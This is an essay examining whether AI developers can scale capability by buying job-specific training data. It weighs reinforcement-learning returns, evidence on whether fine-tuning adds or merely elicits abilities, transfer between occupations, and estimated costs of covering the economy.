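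Training on the smallest set brought the model to an average of 74.1 points across six mathematics tests, with about a seventy-fifth of the computing power that the largest set needed to reach the same score. Progress on the smallest set then stalled, while imitation alone on the largest set brought the model to 77.3. The curve fitted to the reinforcement learning that followed had an asymptote of 84.0, the highest in the study. When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning after a tenth as much imitation on the largest set, the asymptote was 80.7.

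The pattern is less regular than the paper's summary suggests. On average, reinforcement learning had room to add 4.9 points after training on the smallest set, 3.6 after the middle one and 7.3 after the largest. For this model, the evidence that more data leaves more room for later improvement comes mainly from the largest set.

A second, smaller model, from Meta's Llama family, gives clearer evidence. It scored 2.1 before either stage of training. After both stages, its best score was 25.0 with 1,000 examples, between 54 and 57 with about 100,000, and 70.4 with 889,000. The score rose roughly 15 points for every tenfold increase in data, with no sign of flattening across this range. These are measured scores, so they don't depend on a fitted asymptote. A model that begins with little skill in a subject may benefit from much more data before its returns shrink.

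Ding and colleagues also found that a model's lowest loss on unseen examples during imitation predicted its later ceiling in reinforcement learning well, with a correlation of −0.92. More examples lower the loss slowly, as the power laws describe, and a lower loss goes with a higher ceiling. Harder examples also helped when the number of examples was held at about 100,000. These results are all from mathematics, and the researchers leave open whether they hold for other kinds of work.

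### Ord's argument about the cost of reinforcement learning

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning was about to become too expensive to drive much further progress. He started from OpenAI's published charts for o1, its first "reasoning" model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model think for 100 times longer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute was therefore about half as effective as a tenfold increase in thinking time, and going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much of that compute. Charts for OpenAI's next model, o3, showed the same pattern.

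Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pre-training compute than the one before. Earlier estimates suggested that matching one such step would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain, he estimated that it would need a million times more compute to match the same step.

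Developers could ignore these poor returns while reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of their computing power. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used 3.75% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. Ten times more reinforcement learning would have raised the total computing power by only about a third. But once the two stages use equal amounts, ten times more reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord thought xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025 and that other developers were close. He concluded that most of the remaining gains from computing power would come from letting models think for longer, which customers must pay for on every task.

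The evidence for the slope is thin. Ord estimated it mainly from one company's charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 charts. The factor of one million is the product of several rough estimates, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Meta's log-linear result doesn't count against Ord's argument, though, because Ord already assumes a constant gain per tenfold increase.

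A more serious reply to Ord is that methods can improve. Khatri and colleagues raised both the speed of improvement and its asymptote without adding computing power, and their larger model overtook the smaller one with only a sixth of the computing power. Ord could answer that OpenAI was presumably improving its methods between o1 and o3 too, so his slope already includes some of that progress. He could also point out that a larger model takes more computing power to pre-train.

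Some readers objected that what developers train on matters as much as the amount of computing power they use. This objection matters most for economically relevant data. Ord's slope describes how a mathematics score changes as a company spends more on reinforcement learning. It doesn't describe how much a model gains from training on the first thousand tasks in a job it has never practised.

### One recipe's ceiling and the whole route's

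Suppose the model in the worked example has used 100 times C_mid in computing power to train on spreadsheets and scores 0.79. Increasing that tenfold would take another 900 times C_mid and add about 0.005 to the score. The same computing power could raise the scores on 90 jobs the model hasn't trained on from 0.20 to 0.75 each, if each job had its own data and followed the same curve. Each further improvement on one job takes more computing power than the last, whereas the computing power needed to add jobs grows roughly in proportion to their number. Ord's argument therefore applies strongly to a developer that keeps training on the tasks it already has, but much less to one that keeps finding new ones.

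Real jobs won't all follow the same curve. Some will have no reliable grader. In others, the model will almost never succeed at first, so progress will start on the flat part of the S-curve, and a developer may give up before reaching the steep part. If performance on a job has an asymptote of 0.6, it won't rise above 0.6 until the data, the model or the method changes.

Hassid and colleagues say that when a difficult new test is published, AI developers already respond by collecting similar examples and building similar environments, and models often reach top scores within about a year. They consider this a weakness because every new ability requires another round of data and training. This implies that the speed of a takeoff depends on how quickly developers can start training new abilities, as well as on how much each ability improves with more data and training.

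Fine-tuning as a whole has a ceiling only if performance stays flat after developers have tried new tasks, better examples, stricter graders and larger models. The office-work result is far from showing that. Data from the same system was also used to train Nex-N2, a publicly released family of models. Zhao and colleagues report a GDPval rating of 1402 for the version with 35 billion weights and 1585 for the one with 397 billion. The larger version also had more training data, so the difference can't be credited to size alone. But the leveling-off near 1384 was evidently not a limit on what models could learn from this kind of data. Part of the gain came from using a bigger model, which scaling alone would supply.

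## Whether fine-tuning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Many researchers think a bigger pre-trained model raises the ceiling on fine-tuning because pre-training determines what a model can do, and fine-tuning only gets the model to do it reliably, which they call elicitation. If they are right, a developer who buys job data is paying to bring out skills the model already learned in general training, and once fine-tuning has brought out those skills, further progress has to come from scaling alone.

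In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher on openly released models, explains the view by comparing training to Formula 1. Racing teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving the aerodynamics, and the best teams gain more during a season than they do from one chassis to the next. Pre-training corresponds to building the chassis, and fine-tuning to the work done during the season. Lambert's own team raised a small model's average test score from 35 to 48 by changing the fine-tuning and leaving most of the pre-training alone. So the elicitation view allows for large gains from fine-tuning and is only about where they come from. Lambert grants that fine-tuning can teach new skills, but he thinks bringing out old ones is far more efficient. He also admits it's hard to know when a skill is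 entirely new, because the model may have met it somewhere in pre-training.

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, argues that no amount of fine-tuning can bring out an ability that pre-training never supplied. The evidence is an experiment with only 1,000 training examples, each a hard question with a chain of reasoning written by Google's Gemini. After 26 minutes of training on 16 chips to imitate these examples, a model with 32 billion weights went from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. OpenAI's first public reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 44.6%. About half the answers in the training examples were wrong, and training on the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. Yang argues that so few examples can't have taught the model to reason, so they must have taught it to write out reasoning it could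 already do.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* gives similar evidence. Training only thousands to tens of thousands of numbers closed 95% of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At two bytes each, 10,000 numbers take up 20 kilobytes, about as much as a 3,000-word essay, which is little space to store the skills of a new profession.

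These experiments show that the models already had a lot of ability before this fine-tuning, but they don't rule out that fine-tuning can add more. Yang's starting model had already been through general fine-tuning, so some of that ability may not have come from pre-training. A model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the same competition, and Yang leaves open whether training on 1,000 examples could ever match that.

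### The chance of succeeding at least once

To find out what a model can do at all, as opposed to what it usually does, researchers let it attempt the same task many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a test. For a task on which each attempt independently succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model (a pre-trained model before fine-tuning) succeeds 2% of the time on each task in a test. After fine-tuning, it succeeds 90% of the time on 60% of the tasks and never on the other 40%.

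| Measure | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 2% | 54% |
| Pass@8 | 15% | 60% |
| Pass@46 | 61% | 60% |
| Pass@128 | 92% | 60% |
| All 8 of 8 attempts succeed | practically 0% | 26% |

On a single attempt, the fine-tuned model is 27 times as likely to succeed. But the base model overtakes it at 46 attempts, and by 128 attempts it solves tasks that the fine-tuned model never will. The elicitation view predicts this kind of crossover, because fine-tuning has made the model much better at some tasks without enabling it to do any that it couldn't do before.

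### What the base models could already do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this crossing in real models. They compared base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, with versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On all six mathematics tests, the trained versions solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in problems with diagrams, though there they started from models that already had some fine-tuning.

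The base model could solve almost all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could solve. It also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have generated them itself, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

Reinforcement learning can make a model unable to solve problems it could solve before. Probabilities add up to one, so when training makes successful steps more likely, other steps become less likely. If a model usually solves equations by substitution, training on easy problems makes substitution more likely and some rarer method less likely. A few hard problems may need the rarer method, but the model almost never solves those during training, so there are hardly any successes to push the method's probability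 back up.

Yue and colleagues also trained the same model with six reinforcement learning methods, including PPO and GRPO. The base model's pass@256 exceeded every trained model's pass@1 by more than 40 percentage points. So even if reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities the base model already has, these methods failed to bring out much of that ability, which should encourage anyone who hopes to gain a lot from fine-tuning. The runs used only 2,000 training problems, however, and the researchers left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond what its base can do.

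### The same test on tasks with tools

Pre-training text contains a lot of mathematics and code, so a base model may already have unusually many solutions in those areas for fine-tuning to bring out. The text contains far fewer records of anyone operating software step by step, so fine-tuning might have to add more there. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 pairs of openly released models, each pair made up of a base model and its developer's fine-tuned version. The models had between 3 and 35 billion weights and were given up to 128 attempts at each task in three tests: calling software functions over several turns, buying the right product on a simulated shopping site, and a broader test of tool use.

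Base models aren't used to issuing commands, so the researchers gave them a simple set of instructions and a program that accepted loosely formatted commands. This help alone raised the base models' average pass@32 on the function-calling test from 15% to 49%. With it, most base models eventually solved more tasks than their fine-tuned versions. The clearest case was Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights on the shopping test:

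| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds | 0.0% of tasks | 26.0% |
| Some attempts succeed | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| No attempt succeeds | 12.4% | 44.0% |

After fine-tuning, the model solved a quarter of the tasks on every attempt, but the share it never solved more than tripled. With more than about three attempts per task, the base model solved more tasks than the fine-tuned one. The base version of the Gemma model with 4 billion weights, however, still hadn't caught up after 128 attempts. Oh and colleagues found the same tendency in other model families, and suggest that larger models have more to lose because they hold more rare but useful behaviours.

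Their "sharpening tax" measures how much less a model gains from retrying after fine-tuning. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and test. The tax is also positive when the fine-tuned model solves the same tasks in fewer tries, so the base model didn't necessarily solve more tasks in those 36 cases.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the fine-tuned models. In the main experiments, the researchers switched off extended reasoning, one of the main purposes of fine-tuning, in the models that offered it. The developers also haven't published their training data, so the base models may already have trained on records of tool use before the stage the developers call fine-tuning.

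A smaller experiment avoids some of these problems. Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model with 7 billion weights on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. With PPO, pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. They then made the model's choices in its practice attempts more random on puzzles it kept failing and less random on puzzles it had mastered. Pass@1 rose to 61.1% and pass@128 recovered to 69.7%, so much of the loss was a side effect of the training method. But pass@128 was still below its starting point, and no version in these experiments solved more tasks than the model it started from.

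### Lucky answers and long tasks

Pass@k can make a base model look more capable than it is. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved seven AIME problems, each in fewer than 5% of its attempts. One case was unclear, and they found at least one sound solution for five of the other six. The sample is small, but luck evidently doesn't explain most of these correct answers. Nor does it explain the results in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass every test, or in tool use, where graders also check the model's intermediate steps.

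Task length matters more for economic work. Suppose a base model gets each step of a task right 60% of the time and, for simplicity, that one wrong step ruins the result. It completes a ten-step task in 0.6% of attempts, which gives a pass@128 of 54%, so it can do the task by the standards of these studies. On a fifty-step task, it succeeds about once in 124 billion attempts. If fine-tuning raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the fifty-step task 7.7% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 61%.

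None of the individual steps in this example is new, but fine-tuning has made routine a job that no one could have got out of the base model with any realistic budget. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random text would contain the right solution, so the claim that "the base model could already do it" is only meaningful for a stated number of attempts. A mistake is less likely to ruin the job in real work than in the example, because people and models can notice it and go back. But building a financial model takes far more steps than buying a product on a simulated website, and the longer the job, the less we can infer about it from the elicitation results.

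### Evidence that fine-tuning adds abilities

The clearest counterexample is a model with no existing abilities to bring out. Hassid and colleagues, whose competitive-programming result without pre-training was described earlier, also tested a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, on mathematics. The ordinary pre-trained version solved 2.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, or 8.7% under more lenient conditions. A copy with no pre-training, fine-tuned on worked solutions, solved 74.4%. Pre-training followed by the same fine-tuning gave 90.1%. Everything the copy without pre-training could do came from fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can add abilities when there is enough of it.

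When a model imitates a stronger model's worked solutions, it gains skills that the stronger model already has. Yue and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion weights that had imitated DeepSeek's R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested, whereas the version trained with reinforcement learning fell behind. Buying demonstrations from human experts works the same way, except that the skills come from people.

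Fine-tuning can also add knowledge, but it may take much more text than the original sources contain. Elsewhere in the thesis, Yang trained a base model with 8 billion weights on a small library of articles and stories, then tested it with multiple-choice questions, without letting it consult the texts. Training on the texts alone made the model worse. Yang then had GPT-4 write 350 times as much material about how the people and ideas in each text relate to one another, and training on that raised the score from 39.5% to 56.2%. Yang counts this as new knowledge, not greater underlying capability. Without this extra training, the model scored 60.4% when it could look up relevant passages. A company that wants an AI to know its internal procedures may therefore do better to let the AI look them up than to train it on them, although the skill to use them is harder to supply this way.

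Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can add abilities without a teacher. Oh and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, for the claim that prolonged training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. They also cite other researchers who hold that the outcome depends on the training data, and they note that nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and programming. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can add abilities when the training follows a planned order. Yue and colleagues had denied that the standard methods do this.

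The order of tasks might matter because practice on short tasks can make longer ones learnable. The model with 60% success per step will almost never complete a fifty-step task, so reinforcement learning on such tasks has almost no successes to work with. But it completes a five-step task 7.8% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on short tasks raises success per step to 95%, the model will complete fifty-step tasks 7.7% of the time, and the developer can train on those next. Each round only strengthens something the model already did occasionally, but after several rounds it can combine steps in ways that its base model had no realistic chance of producing. This depends on the long task being made of the same steps as the short ones. If the long task also requires a judgement that the short ones never did, such as when to abandon a plan, practice on the short ones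 won't teach that judgement.

Lambert himself has moved in this direction. Oh and colleagues report that he has said elicitation may describe light fine-tuning better than it describes the compute-heavy reinforcement learning now used at the largest developers. None of the studies here tested training on that scale.

### What reliability is worth to an employer

Suppose each attempt at a task costs $1 in computing power and an analyst charges $50 to check it. The base model from the first table succeeds once in 50 attempts on average, so a correct result costs about $2,550. The fine-tuned model needs 1.1 attempts on the tasks it can do, so a correct result costs about $57. Many employers would pay $57, but none would pay $2,550. These costs are the same whether fine-tuning added the ability or brought out one the base model already had.

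If a program can check the result for free, the costs fall to $50 and $1.11. The base model is then worth using on the 40% of tasks that the fine-tuned model never solves. Breadth is valuable where checking is cheap, as with code that has good tests, or where a single success is very valuable. Oh and colleagues mention scientific discovery as an example. But reliability matters much more for most office work, where someone has to read a memo to judge it.

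So even if the elicitation view is entirely correct, job data could still enable AI to do a large part of the economy's work. A measure of takeoff based on what AI could readily take over would count a rise from 2% to 90% as a large gain, whether fine-tuning added the ability or brought it out. The view matters more for how far fine-tuning can go. In the shopping test, the fine-tuned Gemma model failed 44% of the tasks in all 128 attempts at each. Further reinforcement learning on those tasks would have almost no successful attempts to reinforce, even though the base model had solved many of them. The developer could get successful attempts from the base model, start with easier versions of the tasks, or pay people to demonstrate them.

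### Learning from people and passing them

Paying people to demonstrate tasks has a different limit, because few can demonstrate work better than their own. A perfect imitator would make an expert's mistakes as often as the expert does, though a model can do a little better by learning from several people. If three analysts each choose the right accounting treatment 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and a model that always takes the most common choice gets much of that benefit. Learning from several people doesn't correct mistakes that the whole profession makes.

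Graded practice has no such limit in principle. Yue and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning took programs past human level in Atari games and Go, where they discovered strategies on their own. But a program can automatically determine who won each game of Go from the rules. In paid work, people usually write the grader, and a model can surpass them only where they can recognise better work than they can produce. That's common in software, where anyone can time two programs to see which is faster. It's less common in legal strategy, where experienced lawyers may disagree about which brief is stronger and the case goes to court only once.

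Forethought argues that data becomes harder to improve above the level of the best human experts, because developers can no longer draw on skill that people already have or have put into their work. So far, developers have improved their data by filtering out poor text, making more material like the good text, and replacing casual contractors with qualified professionals. Even in demanding programming environments, the task is often to rebuild software that people have already written. To go beyond the best human work, an environment would have to teach a model to write better software than any that exists.

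One way to construct better data is to let a model think for much longer than usual, then train it to produce the result directly. Pass@k shows why this can work. A model with a pass@1 of 54% and a pass@128 of 80% can produce correct solutions to many tasks it usually fails. If a reliable grader picks those out, the developer can train on them and raise pass@1 towards 80% without human demonstrations. This takes a lot of computing power, because each training example may require a hundred attempts. It also stops working where the grader can't tell a better answer from a merely different one.

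Forethought expects a one-time slowdown at the human level, though it allows that the slowdown may be small and thinks progress could still accelerate afterward. In many fields, developers' data has been getting close to expert level for some time. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the last stretch up to the human level can't have been much harder than the earlier ones, but this is only indirect evidence about progress above that level. Smooth progress in software, the obvious field to check, wouldn't tell us much about law or finance, because software has some of the best graders.

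For most existing jobs, the human-quality limit is not the main obstacle. Employers already pay people well below the best in their field, and a model that reliably matched a good professional's demonstrations could do much of the work. The limit matters more in research, where the aim is to do what nobody has done, and in jobs where even the experts perform poorly.

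## How far training carries over between jobs, and what covering the economy would take

If human examples are good enough for most existing jobs, the cost of covering those jobs depends heavily on how much the skills learned in one job carry over to others. The less they carry over, the closer a developer comes to buying data for every job separately.

### The 2023 debate about transfer

In 2023 three forecasters debated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely. They were Ajeya Cotra, who had written the "Bio Anchors" report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who was working at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, who was at Epoch. Habryka published the exchange in *AI Timelines*. Their forecasts differed partly because they had different views on how far training transfers.

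| Forecaster | Median time until AI could do 99% of remote jobs | What they expected of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | Worse than in people, but not a serious obstacle |
| Cotra | 13 years | Worse than in people, leaving gaps that take bigger models or more engineering to fill |
| Erdil | 40 years | No large improvement soon, a main reason why AI would not speed up the economy much |

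Cotra pointed out that human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah, and people now use them to run companies. Language models had nothing like that range, and she leaned slightly towards thinking they would not gain it within a decade. But she thought developers could do without it, because they could train a model directly on the work they most wanted done, such as engineering for AI research. The model would then have instincts for code as a grizzly bear has instincts for catching salmon. It might learn other things slowly, but it could still speed up AI research.

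An AI that could do AI research but couldn't take over the other work of running an AI company would barely change Erdil's estimate of when general AI would arrive. Cotra expected only a few years between such a specialist and a general system, since she thought progress would be very fast once AI could replace research engineers.

Kokotajlo also sketched a scenario that resembles a takeoff driven by job data. In its fourth stage, a developer continually trains a model on tasks from a huge customer base, and the set of tasks it does reliably keeps growing for months without levelling off. Each forecaster estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events reached that stage. Kokotajlo's estimate rose from 70% at the previous stage to 90%, Cotra's from 50% to 75% and Erdil's from 15% to 30%. The stage also included claims that AI researchers had roughly doubled their productivity, so the higher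 estimates don't reflect customer data alone.

Another participant asked Erdil whether a striking demonstration of transfer would change his mind, such as a model trained on platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels becoming decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play. Erdil answered that seeing this in 2025 would probably move him substantially towards the shorter forecasts.

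Progress since then has been faster than Erdil expected. His median scenario had individual AI companies earning around $30 billion a year after ten years. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Cotra later wrote that her own forecast had become much shorter, because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. Neither fact shows that transfer has improved, because developers have also been training models directly on many more kinds of work, which Cotra had said they could do instead of relying on transfer.

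### Experiments that train on one kind of work and test on another

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained a small model on 1,800 written economics questions, then tested it on games it hadn't trained on. On 300 held-back questions of the same kind as the training questions, its accuracy rose from 48.3% to 63.0%. The researchers also had it play ten games against itself, 20 times each, and counted how often play ended in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. That share rose from 59% to 69%. In ten more games against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, its average win rate rose from 49% to 56%.

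The increase in equilibrium play is probably real, though about three-quarters of it comes from two of the ten games. The win rates come from only 100 games for each version of the model, so a difference of 7 points could easily be luck. The model won no games of nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles, before or after training. Zhou and colleagues explain that winning at nim takes a specific formula, whereas their training taught the model to reason about the other player's incentives. The games were also close to the training material, since many of the training questions were about game theory and gave the model practice in much of the reasoning that the games required.

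Surge AI, a company that sells training data, ran a test closer to paid work. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) simulated customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts, with 23 software tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. A judging model scored the attempts against rubrics written by experts. The researchers then tested the trained model on 150 held-back tasks and on three outside tests.

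| Test | What it involves | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back CoreCraft tasks | The same simulated company and tools | 11.4 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service in a different simulated shop | 7.4 |
| Tool Decathlon | Long tasks across 32 software applications | 6.8 |
| BFCL Parallel | Calling several software functions at once | 4.5 |

The pass rate on the held-back tasks rose 11.4 points, from 25.4% to 36.8%. That is more than the 7-point gap on CoreCraft between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The gains on the outside tests were about two-fifths to two-thirds as large, although points on different tests aren't directly comparable. Tool Decathlon has only 108 tasks, so the 6.8-point gain there means about seven more tasks solved.

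Some mistakes that Mehta and colleagues saw in leading models suggest why such training might carry over. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find all of a product's orders from November. The search tool returned at most ten results, and the model treated the first ten as the complete list. A model that learns to request the next page in one company's system can do the same in almost any other. But all three outside tests also reward careful use of software, so they don't show whether support training would make a model better at judging a legal risk. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers credit the transfer they observed to the variety and realism of their tasks and the quality of their rubrics, but claim only that these are "consistent with" it.

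Developers' purchases are indirect evidence that transfer is limited. They buy so many environments because reinforcement learning, as ChinaTalk describes it, is often specific to one domain, such as making slides or analysing data in spreadsheets. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Forethought, which expects data to slow AI progress without stopping it, also considers generalisation from reinforcement learning "fairly limited" so far.

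Outsiders can't easily measure how well the leading models carry skills over to new work, because they would have to know what the models trained on, and developers don't publish that. Cotra made this point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan suggested testing whether a model can use a phrasebook to learn a language that wasn't in its training data. Cotra replied that the version of this test she had seen didn't go as far as fluency.

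### The bill for covering the economy

A rough calculation shows how much the cost of covering the economy depends on transfer. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, divides work into roughly 19,000 tasks. If each one needs 1,000 training tasks, a developer needs 19 million training tasks in total. At $1,000 apiece, they cost $19 billion to buy. Training on them costs about another $46 billion, using Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of computing power per training task.

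If practice on one occupational task helps with many others, a tenth as many training tasks might be enough. But O*NET might list "prepare financial reports" as one task even though two companies can use different software, accounting rules and approval procedures for it. If practice on one version helps little with the others, and each needs its own examples, ten times as many training tasks is a plausible guess.

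| Transfer | Training tasks | Data | Computing power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.9 million | $1.9 billion | $4.6 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Middle case | 19 million | $19 billion | $45.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Weak | 190 million | $190 billion | $456 billion | $646 billion |

The figure of 1,000 training tasks is the weakest assumption. O*NET's roughly 900 occupations have about 20 tasks each, so the middle case allows about 20,000 training tasks per occupation. CoreCraft used 1,000 for one customer support job, and the model still failed almost two-thirds of the held-back tasks. But the office-work experiment described earlier got most of its improvement from its first 2,000 tasks, which covered many kinds of work. The number needed probably varies a lot between jobs.

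The cost of computing power is also uncertain. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training on a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, because each attempt costs $0.10 to $1 and a developer might run 100 to 1,000 attempts. At that rate, computing for the middle case would cost $190 million to $19 billion. Longer tasks would cost more per attempt.

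The calculation leaves out several costs. Building a separate high-quality environment for every occupational task, at $300,000 each, would add $5.7 billion, though many tasks could share one. Buying exclusive rights to the data, at four to five times the price, would raise the middle case's data bill to $76–95 billion. Developers can reuse environments to train a new model, but must pay for the computing power again. Old data also loses value as models improve enough to pass its tasks every time.

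By the same arithmetic, Cotra's substitute for transfer looks cheap if the developer wants to cover only one job. At 20,000 training tasks and $3,400 each, one occupation costs $68 million, or $680 million if transfer is weak. A large developer could afford either amount for AI research engineering. Transfer is so important because there are another 900 or so occupations to cover.

### What developers spend now

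The $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year would buy one million training tasks at $1,000 each, about 5% of the number needed in the middle case but more than half of the number needed if transfer is strong. Redwood Research calculates that the same $1 billion could buy 10 million environments at $100, each representing about an hour of a software engineer's time, or 100,000 at $10,000. The essay suggests that a developer might reasonably spend a twentieth of its budget on environments, so this spending could grow with the budget.

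Mercor's revenue shows how quickly the market is growing. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop general-purpose AI models. By June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and it expected to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, or more than $4 million a day. The full amount billed is still the right figure to compare with the bill for data, because it's what customers pay.

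At June's rate, Mercor would take nine and a half years to supply $19 billion worth of data, or a little over three if its sales doubled every year. Competitors such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing would shorten the time. ChinaTalk reports that American vendors also sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese developers. But the industry's total revenue overstates how fast coverage is growing. Some of the money pays for evaluating models, some buys more data for jobs that developers have already covered, and competing developers often buy data for the same jobs.

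Mercor expects AI startups and large companies outside the AI industry to pay for much of the rest, and forecasts that they will bring it more revenue than the model developers by 2028. When it raised $750 million in November 2026, its chief executive argued that "every job in the economy" will need its own reliable AI agent, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Mercor sells data job by job, so it benefits from this view, just as Surge AI benefits from evidence that one environment improves a model at many kinds of work. If Mercor is right, thousands of firms could share the cost of coverage, but a model trained on one firm's data might never help the others.

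The middle case is within reach of a large developer. Epoch's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. At that rate, the middle case would take about 19 months of spending, and the strong-transfer case two months. The weak-transfer case would cost $646 billion, more than the roughly $448 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend before the end of 2030, most of it on infrastructure. Anthropic also lost $23.3 billion in that quarter, as Rubio-Licht notes, so it would have to persuade investors to pay for even the middle case.

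### Data that firms won't share

Money may not be enough to get firms to share their data. A company's records of how it prices contracts or chooses suppliers can be its advantage over rivals, and those rivals could end up using a model trained on the records. Forethought says the successful sales pitch for business AI today is "we will never train on your data".

A security breach at Mercor in March 2026 gives firms some reason to be cautious. Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely, although Mercor described the effect on customer and contractor data as "very limited". Even an exclusive contract may not keep a method secret. ChinaTalk points out that a vendor who has built an environment for one customer can avoid repeating its mistakes when it builds a similar one for a competitor.

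Barber and Denain list several partnerships between software companies and AI developers, including Benchling's with Anthropic on biology and Shopify's and Stripe's with OpenAI on shopping. They think the software companies probably help build environments or tasks in many of these partnerships. Amazon has instead blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

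Forethought gives two reasons why firms that refuse to share their data might eventually agree. First, an AI developer could offer a firm more than the firm's total expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares, because a model trained on the firm's data could create far more value across the economy than the firm could alone. Second, the developer could fine-tune a model that only that firm can use, so the firm keeps its advantage. Once one company in a competitive industry had such a model, its competitors would find it hard to keep refusing.

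The first offer makes sense only once AI can turn the data into a lot of value. Forethought accepts that the potential gain is much smaller today, and that this helps explain why firms don't sell. This is a problem for a takeoff driven by job data, because the developer needs the data to make its AI valuable but may not be able to afford the data until the AI is already valuable. Exclusive models avoid some of this problem, but learning is slower when firms don't pool their data. A bank with 5,000 analysts might have enough examples of its own, but a shipping broker with 12 employees wouldn't. Forethought also acknowledges that managers may not trust the AI developer, that employees may resist training their replacements, and that legal barriers may delay some uses of customer data.

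### Work that can't be practised quickly

Reinforcement learning needs a score, which for some work takes months to arrive. In the 2023 debate, Habryka explained the idea that tasks with slower feedback are harder for AI to learn. Someone balancing a broom finds out in under a second whether a movement worked, while someone running a company may wait a year to find out whether a decision did.

The delay adds up because training happens in rounds. The spreadsheet experiment described earlier used 60 training steps. If each step had to wait three months for a sales campaign to succeed or fail, the same training would take 15 years. Running many campaigns at once wouldn't shorten the wait between steps. A simulated market gives scores immediately, but someone has to specify how customers respond, which the company often doesn't know.

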